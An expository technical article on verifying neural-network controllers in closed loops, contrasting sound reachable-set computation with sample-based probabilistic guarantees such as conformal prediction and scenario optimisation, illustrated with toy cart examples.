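# Sound and probabilistic parts of closed-loop safety claims that use sampled trajectories

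## Closed-loop verification and the use of sampled trajectories

Closed-loop verification is the attempt to prove, before anyone relies on a controller, that the controller and the system it steers will stay out of states their designers have ruled out. The two form a closed loop because the controller picks an action based on the system's state, and that action changes the state the controller reads at the next time step. Here the controller is a neural network whose weights come from training rather than an engineer's derivation, so nobody can tell from its formula whether it is safe.

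There are two broad ways to examine such a loop: computing with whole sets of states, which covers every behaviour at once, and running simulations from sampled starting points, then drawing conclusions from the results. Some methods mix the two, and then it takes some care to work out what one can conclude from a verdict of "safe".

A common test case is the cart-pole, a cart on a rail with a pole hinged to it, which the controller must balance upright by moving the cart. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, describes a version with a pole 0.41 metres long. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The initial set, where the loop may start, allows positions and angles within 0.1 of zero and velocities within 0.05. The horizon, or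 time under study, is 10 seconds, and the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so it makes 500 decisions. Between seconds 8 and 10, the position, angle and angular velocity must all lie within 0.001 of zero. The unsafe set is every other state during those two seconds.

For an aircraft landing under the control of a network, the initial set contains the positions and headings from which it may begin the approach, the horizon runs to touchdown, and the unsafe set includes every state in which the wheels touch down off the runway.

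### Reachable tubes and sound verdicts

In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write the whole loop as a single function, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), where π is the network, f is the system it controls (the "plant"), and g(x) is the state one step after x. Applying g to every state in the initial set X₀ gives X₁, the reachable set at step 1. Applying g again gives X₂, and so on up to the horizon T. The sequence X₀, X₁, …, X_T is the reachable tube, and the loop is safe if no set in the tube intersects the unsafe set for its time step.

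The exact tube usually cannot be computed. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *POLAR-Express* that exact reachability is undecidable for general nonlinear systems, so no algorithm can answer the question in every case. Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more. If this larger set does not overlap the unsafe set, the loop cannot reach an unsafe state. An overlap does not show that the loop is unsafe, because it may contain only states the loop cannot reach. The procedure in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore returns either "verified" or "inconclusive".

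A method is sound if its "safe" verdict is always true when its stated assumptions hold. Those assumptions include the model of the loop, so the verdict covers only the loop that was modelled. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved that a certain pendulum controller meets its requirement, while a fourth, immrax, found a trajectory that violates it. No tool had made a mistake; they had analysed different loops. The three tools modelled a controller that reads the state at intervals and holds its action in between, as the benchmark prescribes, while immrax modelled one that reacts continuously. Akinwande and colleagues, who replaced the continuous motion with discrete time steps, also list the pendulum's requirement as one that fails.

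### One step of interval propagation

Take a cart whose state is a single number x, its distance from the middle of a rail. It starts anywhere between −1 and 1, and the unsafe set is everything at distance 2 or more. At each step the cart moves by the amount the network puts out, so the next state is x + π(x). The network has two neurons:

π(x) = −0.5 · ReLU(x) + 0.5 · ReLU(−x)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Here π(x) simplifies to −0.5x, so the controller halves the distance to zero at every step and the loop is safe.

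Interval propagation goes through the formula one operation at a time, without such algebra, and bounds each result from below and above. For x in [−1, 1], each ReLU term lies in [0, 1], so the control lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding the interval for x to the interval for the control gives [−1.5, 1.5], which is three times as wide as the true reachable set, [−0.5, 0.5]. The computed interval still doesn't reach 2, which proves that the cart is safe after one step from all of the infinitely many starting positions.

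The second step begins from [−1.5, 1.5], because that is all the method has kept.

| Step | True reachable set | Computed interval | Verdict for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | safe |
| 1 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1.5, 1.5] | safe |
| 2 | [−0.25, 0.25] | [−2.25, 2.25] | inconclusive |
| 3 | [−0.125, 0.125] | [−3.375, 3.375] | inconclusive |

By step 10 the computed interval extends past 57 on either side of the middle, while the cart is actually within 0.001 of it. The interval for the control was exact, so the error comes from the addition, which pairs the position x = 1 with the control +0.5, although the network outputs +0.5 only at x = −1. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) objected to earlier methods on this ground in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, since a controller does not apply both of its extremes at every state.

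The remedy is to track how the control depends on the state. For every x in [−1, 1], the control of the toy network lies between −0.75x − 0.25 and −0.75x + 0.25. Adding x gives a next state between 0.25x − 0.25 and 0.25x + 0.25, so over the initial set the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. This bound is exact for the toy network. Linear bounds of this kind are central to α,β-CROWN and several tools in the competition, but on real networks they introduce some overapproximation at every nonlinear operation.

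### How the error grows over the horizon

A second source of error is the shape of the sets. Suppose a tool stores every reachable set as an upright box, and the dynamics rotate the set by 45 degrees at each step. An upright box around a tilted square has sides about 1.41 times as long, so after eight steps the true square is back where it began, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that this wrapping effect made errors compound rapidly in methods that directly joined the set computations for network and plant. Akinwande and colleagues suspect it is why their tool, CLIPPER, which reports boxes, gives looser results than a rival with more flexible shapes on benchmarks where a vehicle turns. Carrying the linear bounds across several steps, or the whole horizon, instead of boxing the set each time reduces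 this error. Splitting the initial set into pieces and analysing each separately also helps, but takes more computing time.

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, measured the growth on a quadrotor drone by dividing the volume of their computed sets by the volume that densely sampled trajectories filled. For the continuous-time controller, the median ratio was 1.86 at the base horizon and 18.6 at five times that horizon. These figures understate the growth because they exclude the 42% of cases in which the computed volume became infinite. Splitting the initial set into eight reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the infinite cases to 24%. With a learned discrete-time model of the same drone, the ratio rose only from 1.32 to 1.89, so the growth depends a good deal on the system and the method.

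The competition fairly represents what sound tools could do by mid-2026. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, with networks of at most about a thousand neurons, and Sasaki and colleagues found the list of solved instances essentially unchanged from 2025. Only CORA proved anything about the cart-pole, and only after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its width in each of the four dimensions, which leaves under 3% of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the high frequency of control steps makes this benchmark difficult. No tool proved the full spacecraft-docking benchmark, where CORA's simulations looked stable but its reachable set exploded.

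Failures like these can be due more to the tool than to the controller. JuliaReach could verify the competition's quadrotor only for an initial set a hundredth as wide in six dimensions. CORA verified the full set in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach verified it in just under an hour by splitting it into 1,024 pieces. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues reported that CLIPPER certified six of the eight discrete-time instances whose requirements hold, more than any of the five tools they compared it with. None of the six tools certified the other two, a quadrotor and the docking spacecraft.

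### What a simulated trajectory shows

A simulation from x = 0.8 in the toy example gives 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on. Strictly, this establishes what happens from that initial state only, not from nearby states such as 0.81.

A single trajectory can disprove the claim that every initial state is safe, though it cannot prove it. If the trajectory enters the unsafe set, the only remaining step is to check that the simulator's numerical error did not cause the apparent violation. CORA first runs random simulations to search for a violation, and when it finds one, it recomputes the run with sets because simulation alone is not sound.

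Sampled trajectories are weaker evidence that a controller is safe. Suppose training has left a flaw in the toy network, so that it pushes the cart outwards past 2 from starting positions between 0.900 and 0.901. A few extra neurons with large weights are enough to produce such a spike in the network's output. This band is 1/2000 of the initial set. If a thousand starting positions are drawn uniformly at random, there is about a 61% chance that they all miss the band and every run is clean, even though the controller is unsafe. Interval propagation would account for the spike, because its bound on the control has to cover the network's output at every position. It would correctly return "inconclusive".

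Sampled trajectories are sometimes the only information available about a closed loop. A sound tool needs the loop in a form it can break into parts. α,β-CROWN, for example, works on a graph of elementary operations and needs a valid bound for each one. Many simulators are large compiled programs that take a state and return the next one without exposing any equations. People can run such a simulator on individual states as often as they like, but they cannot propagate a set of states through it.

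Camera images raise a similar difficulty. A landing aircraft's network may take pixels as input rather than the aircraft's position, so a set computation would need a formula for the camera's image from every possible position and in all lighting conditions. Such a formula rarely exists, but photographs and rendered images are easy to collect as samples.

High dimension is a more debatable reason for sampling. Splitting the initial set is one of the main ways to tighten loose bounds, and halving each of 40 dimensions would give about a trillion pieces. By contrast, the number of simulations needed to estimate a failure rate to a given precision does not depend on the dimension. But sound analysis can still work well in high dimension. Shen and Chou computed bounding sets for six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables, in 0.2 seconds. In the position coordinates, these sets were on average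 only 1.37 times as wide as the region covered by 100,000 sampled trajectories, which took 2.2 seconds to compute. Their bounds were much looser on a ten-joint arm with 40 state variables, at nearly twice the sampled width in one direction, and 512 splits removed only about half of the excess.

### A hybrid pipeline

A method that uses both sampled trajectories and sound set computation is a hybrid pipeline. In outline, most of them do four things:

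1. Simulate the closed loop from a number of initial states.
2. Use the trajectories to fit or guess something. It may be a way of cutting up the initial set, a simpler model to analyse in place of the real loop (a surrogate), or a bound on how far apart two neighbouring trajectories can drift (a discrepancy function).
3. Compute reachable sets soundly, with the product of step 2 as an input.
4. Report a verdict.

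The third step is a proof in either case, but whether the whole safety claim is proved depends on what the second step produced. Suppose sampled trajectories of the toy cart are used to choose where to cut the initial set, the cut is made at zero, and a sound tool then analyses each part with the real equations. On [0, 1] the first ReLU passes its input through and the second is zero, so the bounds become tighter. If poor samples led to a useless cut, the tool would waste time or return "inconclusive". It could not return a false "safe", because the two parts cover the initial set wherever the cut falls.

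Now suppose the same cart, with the same flaw, is a black box. An engineer runs it from a thousand random positions, fits the model "next state = 0.5x", and finds that every observed next state was within 0.01 of the model's prediction. Sound interval arithmetic on the fitted model, with 0.01 added on each side, gives [−0.51, 0.51] after one step and [−0.265, 0.265] after two. The computation is correct and the verdict is "safe", but the cart still leaves the rail when it starts from 0.9005. The 0.01 error bound was a premise of the sound part of the pipeline, and its only support was a sample that happened to miss the band.

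The same choice arises in real proposals. Shen and Chou say that their planner's guarantees hold with respect to the learned dynamics, and suggest that users could build in calibrated bounds on the model's error. These could come, for instance, from conformal prediction, which uses a ranked sample of past errors to bound the next error with a chosen probability. With such a bound, the verdict would apply to the real robot as well as the model, but it would also become probabilistic. The form of guarantee determines whether the probability refers to the draw of the samples, the next run, or the share of initial states that are safe.

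For any hybrid pipeline, it matters whether the verdict depends on the samples being representative. One way to check is to ask whether the pipeline could call an unsafe loop safe if the trajectories were chosen as badly as possible, say all from one corner of the initial set.

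## What different safety guarantees say

Suppose a cart starts at a position x, chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1 on a one-metre stretch of rail, then drives towards a wall and brakes. The simulator of the real loop is a black box, so the engineers analyse a surrogate, and a sound tool proves that the surrogate stops 0.10 metres short of the wall from every x. The deviation is the distance the real cart rolls past the surrogate's stopping point, and the cart crashes if the deviation exceeds the 0.10 metres of clearance.

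The deviation is 0.02 metres for almost every initial state x. The exception is a spike 0.0012 wide near x = 0.7, where the deviation rises linearly from 0.02 to 0.50 metres and then falls back. The deviation exceeds 0.10 metres over the middle five-sixths of the spike, a band 0.001 wide, so 0.1% of initial states lead to a crash.

The engineers don't know about the spike. They run the real loop from 1,000 random positions and enlarge the surrogate's reachable tube by the largest deviation they observe. If the enlarged tube stays off the wall, they report "safe". All 1,000 runs miss the crash band with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, and in that case the engineers report "safe". Whether that verdict is a mistake depends on the guarantee they attach to it.

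### Five claims in words and symbols

Let U be the set of initial states from which the real loop becomes unsafe, and let μ(U) be the probability that a random initial state lies in U, which is 0.001 for the cart. Drawing new samples can change the verdict but not U. A claim that involves samples therefore limits how often the pipeline reports "safe" when it should not. Below, P_S is the probability over the draw of the samples, and P_S,x is the probability over both the samples and one fresh initial state x.

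| Claim | In words | In symbols | The cart, with 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Every initial state is safe | "safe" implies U = ∅ | False |
| Worst-case with confidence | With probability at least 1−β over the samples, every initial state is safe if the verdict is "safe" | P_S("safe" and U ≠ ∅) ≤ β | False for any β below 0.37 |
| Two-layer | With probability at least 1−β over the samples, at most a fraction ε of initial states is unsafe if the verdict is "safe" | P_S("safe" and μ(U) > ε) ≤ β | True for β = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 1.4% |
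| Marginal | A "safe" verdict followed by an unsafe fresh run has probability at most α | P_S,x("safe" and x ∈ U) ≤ α | True for α = 0.04% |
| Asymptotic | One of the sample-based claims, but only in the limit | The inequality holds as N → ∞ | Can be badly wrong at N = 1,000 |

The probability β describes the procedure before anyone draws the samples, not the chance that this particular cart is safe. Every "safe" verdict for this cart is wrong as a worst-case claim, however small β is.

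The order of "every" and "with probability" matters too. A method could bound the deviation correctly everywhere except in a window 0.001 wide, placed at random on each draw. At any given starting position, the bound would hold with probability of about 99.9%, but the probability that it holds at every starting position would be zero, because each draw leaves a window somewhere. A worst-case claim with confidence must therefore give the probability that the bound holds at all starting positions at once.

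Samples alone also cannot support a useful guarantee of the form "99% at each starting position" for a loop with random outcomes. Duchi's *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* restates an impossibility result by Vladimir Vovk. If the inputs are continuous, a method that guarantees coverage 1−α at each individual input without assumptions about the distribution must, at almost every input, return an infinitely long interval with probability at least 1−α.

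Each of these claims implies the next weaker one. A sound method with true premises never reports "safe" when U is nonempty, so it satisfies the worst-case claim with confidence for any β. That claim implies a two-layer claim with the same β and any ε, because the unsafe fraction is zero when U is empty. A two-layer claim implies a marginal claim with α = ε + β, because the next run can fail only if the draw was unlucky, which has probability at most β, or if the new initial state falls in the unsafe fraction, which has probability at most ε.

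Markov's inequality converts a marginal claim into a two-layer claim with β = α/ε, because a nonnegative quantity with average α exceeds ε with probability at most α/ε. The resulting bound can be much weaker than one calculated directly. For the cart's pipeline, the chance of a "safe" verdict followed by a crash is 0.37 × 0.001, or about 0.037%. With ε = 1%, the conversion gives β = 3.7%, while a direct calculation from the 1,000 clean runs gives 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

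A two-layer claim with ε above zero does not imply a worst-case claim with confidence, however small ε is, because the unsafe band can always be narrower than ε. The worst-case claim needs an extra assumption, such as a Lipschitz constant for the deviation that is small enough to rule out the spike.

An asymptotic claim gives no guarantee for a finite sample, and in the cart example it can be far off. The usual 95% interval for a failure rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. If none of the 1,000 runs crashes, the observed rate and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval contains only zero, which would mean that the cart never crashes. This happens in 37% of sets of 1,000 runs, and the "95%" interval contains the true crash rate in only 63% of sets.

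### How many clean runs a two-layer claim needs

The two-layer claim for the cart comes from a short calculation. Suppose the unsafe fraction is larger than ε. One random run is then clean with probability below 1−ε, and N independent runs are all clean with probability below (1−ε)^N. If N is large enough that

(1−ε)^N ≤ β,

then a loop with an unsafe fraction above ε passes the test with probability at most β. Solving for N gives the zero-failure rule:

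N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1−ε)).

For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the right-hand side is 1,374.6, so the engineers need 1,375 clean runs. With only 1,000, they can keep β at 10⁻⁶ and accept a larger ε. Setting (1−ε)^1000 equal to 10⁻⁶ gives ε = 1.37%, shown in the table as about 1.4%. The cart's true unsafe fraction is 0.1%, well below this bound, so the claim holds.

The number of runs in this formula depends much more strongly on the precision ε than on the confidence parameter β. Reducing β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² doubles the number of runs, whereas dividing ε by ten multiplies it by about ten.

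The same rule applies to the pipeline, although it measures deviations rather than counting crashes. With probability at least 1−β, at most a fraction ε of initial states have deviations larger than the maximum observed in the N runs. Chen and Zhou proved bounds of this kind in *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (1999) without assuming that the measured quantity has a continuous distribution. The cart example requires this generality because the deviation is exactly 0.02 metres at 99.88% of starting positions.

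If some runs fail, the binomial distribution replaces (1−ε)^N. For k failures in N runs, the bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability β. A crash in one of the cart's 1,000 runs would disprove the worst-case claim but raise the two-layer bound at β = 10⁻⁶ only from 1.4% to 1.7%.

The runs must be independent, and they must not be used to choose what they test. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, recommend the holdout method, which keeps a fresh batch of runs for testing. They estimated a reachable set for the Duffing oscillator, a standard chaotic system, from 1,500 simulated endpoints and tested it on 1,500 more. With β = 10⁻⁹, the fraction of endpoints outside the estimate was at most 1.8%, and the whole calculation took 10 to 15 seconds. An older method, which fitted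 the estimate to all 3,000 endpoints and then solved the problem again with each one left out in turn, took about 22 minutes and gave a bound of 3.5%.

### Split conformal prediction

The zero-failure rule takes the largest observed deviation as its bound, so one freak run can spoil it. Conformal prediction allows a chosen share of the runs to lie above the bound. In the split version, which Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, use throughout their survey, the engineers first build the surrogate from training data. They then do the following:

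1. Choose an error rate α before looking at any calibration data.
2. Run the real loop K more times and record a score for each run, for instance its deviation from the surrogate.
3. Sort the scores and compute the rank p = ⌈(K+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use the p-th smallest score as the bound. If p is larger than K, the bound is infinite.

The proof uses symmetry. A fresh run and the K calibration runs give K+1 scores from the same distribution, so the fresh score is equally likely to take any place in the sorted list. It is among the p smallest with probability at least p/(K+1), and p is rounded up so that this is at least 1−α. The proof assumes no model of the loop and no particular shape for the distribution.

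With 60 calibration runs and α = 0.05, the rank is 61 × 0.95 = 57.95, rounded up to 58. The fresh run's deviation is no larger than the 58th smallest calibration deviation with probability 58/61, or 95.1%.

This is a marginal claim, meaning that the 95.1% is an average over all the calibration samples the engineers might draw. Once they have drawn one, the bound is a fixed number, and a fixed share of future runs stays within it. This share is the realised coverage. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the realised coverage across calibration samples follows a Beta distribution with parameters K+1−l and l, where l is (K+1)α rounded down. In this example, the distribution is Beta(58, 3).

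Its mean is 58/61, but its spread is considerable. The realised coverage falls below 95% whenever at most two of the 60 scores lie in the top 5% of the distribution. The binomial formula puts the chance of that at about 42%. In about 5% of draws, the coverage is even below 90%. (Tied scores, as in the cart example, can only raise the coverage.)

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) used conformal prediction to train failure predictors for a toy problem, with a guaranteed error rate of 5%. The average error rate over many training sets stayed within that limit, but many individual predictors exceeded it.

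Whether the average is good enough depends on who relies on it. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tuned a driver warning system, aiming to miss fewer than 5% of dangerous situations. Thirty recorded dangerous situations are enough for a marginal claim at that level. They are too few for a two-layer claim with high confidence, because a system that misses 5% would still catch all 30 with probability 0.95^30, or 21%. Luo and colleagues argue that the marginal claim suits an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one such situation, but is less reassuring to a company with a large fleet, whose failures may be correlated. Sharing a calibration sample could cause such correlation, since an unlucky draw affects every car that uses it.

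Raising the rank turns the marginal claim into a two-layer one. If the engineers use the largest of their 60 scores instead of the 58th smallest, the chance that realised coverage is below 95% drops from 42% to 0.95^60, or 4.6%, the same calculation as in the zero-failure rule.

Many papers instead raise the rank by a general formula, replacing the level 1−α with 1−α+√(ln(1/β)/(2K)). This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses the formula because its controller keeps a single calibration set throughout operation, which is the right reason to give up the marginal claim. But the formula requires many runs when α is small. For α = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound is finite only with more than 69,000 runs. A sharper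 formula, which Lindemann and colleagues also give, requires about 7,200, and taking the largest score requires 1,375.

### Conformal prediction, scenario optimisation and the holdout method

Two-layer claims about reachable sets come from three literatures. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) studied how the three are related in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*. The holdout method leaves an estimated set unchanged and counts how many fresh endpoints fall outside it. Conformal prediction grows or shrinks the set until it contains the required number of calibration endpoints. Scenario optimisation looks for the smallest set of a given shape that contains the samples, and may discard k of them to make the set smaller.

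Dietrich and colleagues' comparison of conformal prediction with the holdout method depends on when the engineer chooses the error rate α. Conformal prediction requires α in advance, so one who has already counted k endpoints outside the set cannot use k to choose it. They therefore prove the conformal bound for every possible count from 0 to K at once. Each count then gets only β/(K+1) of the permitted failure probability, and the resulting bound is always looser than the holdout bound.

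In an experiment on the Duffing oscillator with β = 10⁻⁹, averaged over 50 trials, the holdout method bounded the fraction outside the set at 2.26% and conformal prediction at 2.80% with 1,500 test samples. With 15,000, the bounds were 0.73% and 0.84%. The sets were almost the same size, so the gap comes from how each bound is proved rather than from the oscillator.

Dietrich and colleagues prove that conformal prediction and scenario optimisation can give identical sets. Once the shape of the set is fixed, both methods sort the scores and use one of them as the threshold, so they give the same set whenever they keep the same number of samples.

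But the theorem ties the agreement to a formula for ε that fails at useful confidence levels. With S samples, ε is roughly 1/(2S ln(1/β)). For S = 1,500 and β = 10⁻⁹ this is 0.000016, whereas conformal prediction with as many samples returns the whole space for any error rate below 1/1,501, or 0.00067. The formula's ε reaches that threshold only if β is above 0.6, which means a confidence below 40%. Dietrich and colleagues report that solving their conditions jointly was numerically unstable, and they set the values by hand in their experiments.

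In those experiments, with an error rate of 5% and β = 10⁻⁹, the two methods gave nearly the same set with 72,347 samples but not with 1,047. With 1,047 samples, conformal prediction reduced the volume of the original ellipsoid by 3.2 and scenario optimisation by only 0.2, but the conformal guarantee was weaker. The conformal rank leaves out 51 samples at that size, which keeps the coverage at 95% on average and within five percentage points of 95% with high confidence. Scenario optimisation discarded only six samples because it had to keep the coverage above 95% in all but a billionth of draws.

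They recommend the holdout method for tight bounds with few assumptions, or scenario optimisation when the set and its guarantee should come from one calculation. They see conformal prediction as mainly useful for repairing a poor initial estimate.

Coppola and Mazo (2025) object more strongly in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*. They argue that the two-layer version of conformal prediction is the wrong tool for estimating how often a system fails, and that several published safety guarantees rest on this misuse. Their main example has only two calibration runs. Suppose the true crash probability is 60%, and the engineers choose a level at which the predictor answers "safe or crash" if both runs crash and "safe" otherwise. The theorem guarantees that in at least 25% of draws of the two calibration runs, the answer is right for at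 least half of future runs.

The guarantee holds only because of the 36% of draws in which both runs crash. The predictor then answers "safe or crash", which is always right but useless. In the other 64% it answers "safe" and is right only 40% of the time. An engineer who sees one crash and one clean run might conclude, with 25% confidence, that the crash probability is at most 50%. Coppola and Mazo reply that the theorem concerns how often the predicted set is right and does not estimate the crash probability. For that, they recommend binomial confidence intervals, such as the Clopper–Pearson interval from 1934, whose limits depend on the number of crashes.

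They are right about the argument, but the disputed figure of 50% can be justified another way. For one crash in two runs, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit at 25% confidence is also 50%. This limit is valid because it comes from a rule that assigns a different limit to each possible crash count and is right at least 25% of the time.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) sets α to (k+1)/(N+1) after counting k failures in N runs. Coppola and Mazo reject this step, as do Dietrich and colleagues. But putting this α into the Beta distribution gives exactly the holdout bound on the failure probability, as an identity in Dietrich and colleagues' own proof shows. A paper that takes this step therefore needs a different proof and can usually keep its bound.

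### One fresh trajectory and the whole tube

All of these methods bound the behavior of one more run from the same distribution, whereas a reachable tube contains every possible run. If a statistical tube has 99% coverage, the next trajectory will probably stay inside it, but the true reachable tube may extend far beyond it.

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, describe the gap in terms of two errors. The first is the probability that lies outside the estimated set, and the second is the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point of the estimated or true set lies from the other set. If the true set has a thin spike, the first error can be tiny while the second is large. If all 1,000 of the cart's runs miss the spike, the estimate misses only 0.12% of the probability, but the largest real deviation is 0.48 metres beyond the estimate.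 Liu and colleagues point out that a small first error does not guarantee a small second one without further assumptions about the initial set, the dynamics and the sampling.

Calibrating a separate bound for each time step can also lead to overclaiming. The cart-pole controller in the 2026 competition makes 500 decisions in one run. If engineers calibrate a 99% bound for each step, the next trajectory stays within the bound at any given step with probability 99%, but the chance that it breaks at least one of the 500 bounds can be far above 1%. Scoring each run by its largest deviation over all 500 steps avoids this, because the resulting bound covers every step of the next trajectory together. The bound still covers one trajectory rather than the tube.

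The meaning of ε also depends on where the samples came from. The cart's 0.1% assumes that all starting positions are equally likely. If workers always park the cart at x = 0.7, it will crash on every run without making either the two-layer claim or the marginal claim false. A worst-case claim doesn't depend on how often workers use each starting position.

### Probability inside the model

A guarantee can be probabilistic without using any samples. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes near. In the model, the pilot's own aircraft accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time after an instruction to climb or descend, because pilots do not follow such advice perfectly. The other aircraft is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate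 downwards or hold its vertical speed.

Katz and colleagues bound the probability of a near collision from above with a sound calculation. They divide the state space into cells, and a verification tool finds every piece of advice the network could give anywhere in each cell. For each possible outcome of the random accelerations, they find all the cells the aircraft could reach and take the one with the highest collision probability. They weight these worst cases by the probabilities of the outcomes, add them up, and keep the result for the most dangerous advice. In symbols, the bound for a cell c is

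Pr(c) = max over advice a of Σᵢ pᵢ · max over reachable cells c′ of Pr(c′),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and the reachable cells depend on both a and i. Cells that overlap the collision region have a bound of 1.

Suppose, to simplify, that only the pilot's own acceleration is uncertain, with three outcomes of probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the worst cells reachable under these outcomes have bounds of 0, 0.01 and 0.1 respectively, the bound for the present cell is 0.003 + 0.02 = 0.023. Every rounding is pessimistic, so the true probability in the model cannot be higher.

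The result is a worst-case claim about a probability, of the form "for every initial state, the probability of a near collision is at most p". The bound does not depend on a random sample, so it has no β, and collecting more data would not make p smaller. Using finer cells might, because they reduce the over-approximation.

This differs from a two-layer claim even when the percentages match. If 1% of a deterministic cart's initial states are unsafe, the cart crashes every time it starts from one of them. If noise instead gives every initial state a 1% risk of a crash, a cart that crashes will probably succeed on a second attempt from the same state.

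Katz and colleagues chose the 20% when they built the model, so it is a premise of their calculation. If someone estimated it from recorded flights instead, the guarantee would also depend on which flights were sampled. They could compute an upper confidence limit on the rate of wrong responses and use it in a calculation that is valid for every rate up to that limit. The resulting guarantee would contain both kinds of probability: with probability at least 1−β over the recorded flights, the risk of a near collision is at most p from every initial state.

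## When samples only speed up or guide the proof

A pipeline that uses samples can sometimes still make a worst-case claim. The toy cart analysis used sampled trajectories to choose where to cut the initial set, and a bad choice could waste time but could not lead to a false "safe". The replacement test generalises this. If the pipeline would still return "safe" only when that is true, even with arbitrary numbers in place of all those it derived from samples, its claim is worst-case. The samples then affect only the speed of the analysis, the tightness of its bounds, or whether it reaches an answer.

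Let V(D) be the verdict when the sample-derived numbers are D, and let U again be the set of initial states from which the loop becomes unsafe. The pipeline passes if, for every possible D, V(D) = "safe" implies U = ∅. This condition involves no probability, so the runs need not be independent and may even be picked by hand.

The claim has to stay fixed while the test changes the sample-derived numbers. A controller's weights also come from data, but the test doesn't change them because they are part of the loop under study. The same applies to a surrogate's weights when the claim is about the surrogate loop. When the claim is about the real loop, however, the surrogate's weights count as sample-derived numbers, and arbitrary ones would make the claim false.

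A claim can fail the test without being statistical. For example, simulations on a fine grid can support a worst-case claim if the engineers know a Lipschitz constant, even though altering the simulated values would invalidate the argument.

### Las Vegas and Monte Carlo algorithms

Computer scientists make a similar distinction among randomised algorithms. A Las Vegas algorithm is always right but may run for a long time. Quicksort, for example, sorts a list by picking a random element, separating the smaller elements from the larger ones, and repeating this on each part. Unlucky picks make it slow, but it always sorts the list correctly.

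A Monte Carlo algorithm may return a wrong answer. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, checks whether a number is prime by trying random smaller numbers, any of which may prove it composite. The answer "composite" is always correct, but the answer "prime" may be wrong. A composite number passes each round with probability at most 1/4, so it passes 20 rounds with probability below one in a trillion. This bound depends on the randomness, because someone who knows the 20 numbers in advance can construct a composite that passes.

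A pipeline that passes the replacement test is like a Las Vegas algorithm that may also return "inconclusive". Simulating a loop and calling it safe when no run crashes is closer to the Miller–Rabin primality test, but the guarantee is much weaker. For any composite number, at least three quarters of the possible bases show that it is composite, whereas an unsafe loop may crash from an arbitrarily small share of its initial states.

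### Simulation-guided partitioning

Splitting the initial set tightens sound bounds, but many cells in a uniform grid don't help. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) uses simulations to decide where to split. In one example, a network predicts the position of the end of a two-jointed robot arm. A uniform grid needed 16,384 cells and 4.4 seconds to bound the network's output. Guided by 1,000 simulations, the paper's method found the same bounds with 397 cells in 0.14 seconds.

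Everett and colleagues adapted the idea to closed loops in 2021. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Simulate the loop from random initial states and record, for each time step, the smallest box that contains the simulated states.
2. Compute a sound reachable tube for the whole initial set, and put the set and its tube on a list.
3. Take from the list the cell whose tube extends farthest beyond the sampled boxes.
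4. If its tube lies inside the sampled boxes at every time step, add the tube to the result and leave the cell whole.
5. Otherwise cut the cell in half, compute a sound tube for each half, and put both on the list.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the list is empty or time runs out, then add the tubes of all cells still on the list to the result.

Step 4 saves work because the true reachable set already reaches the edges of the sampled box. Tightening a tube that lies inside that box could not shrink the overall bounds.

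Suppose simulations of the toy cart from −0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 give next states of −0.45, 0.15 and 0.4, so the sampled box is [−0.45, 0.4]. For a cell [a, b] of positive positions, interval propagation gives [a − 0.5b, b − 0.5a]. The cell [0.25, 0.5] gives [0, 0.375], which lies inside the sampled box, so the algorithm leaves it whole. The cell [0.75, 1] gives [0.25, 0.625], which extends outside the box, so the algorithm cuts it further. Once all cells are 0.25 wide, the bound on the next state is [−0.625, 0.625], compared with [−1.5, 1.5] for the uncut set.

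If arbitrary numbers replaced the sampled box, the result would still contain the true reachable set. With [−100, 100], the algorithm accepts the whole initial set at once and returns [−1.5, 1.5]. With [5, 6], no cell ever qualifies, and the algorithm keeps cutting cells until time runs out. The result is sound in both cases because the cells in the result and on the list together always cover the initial set, and each has a sound tube. If the network had the flaw between 0.900 and 0.901, the tubes would include the crash wherever the samples fell.

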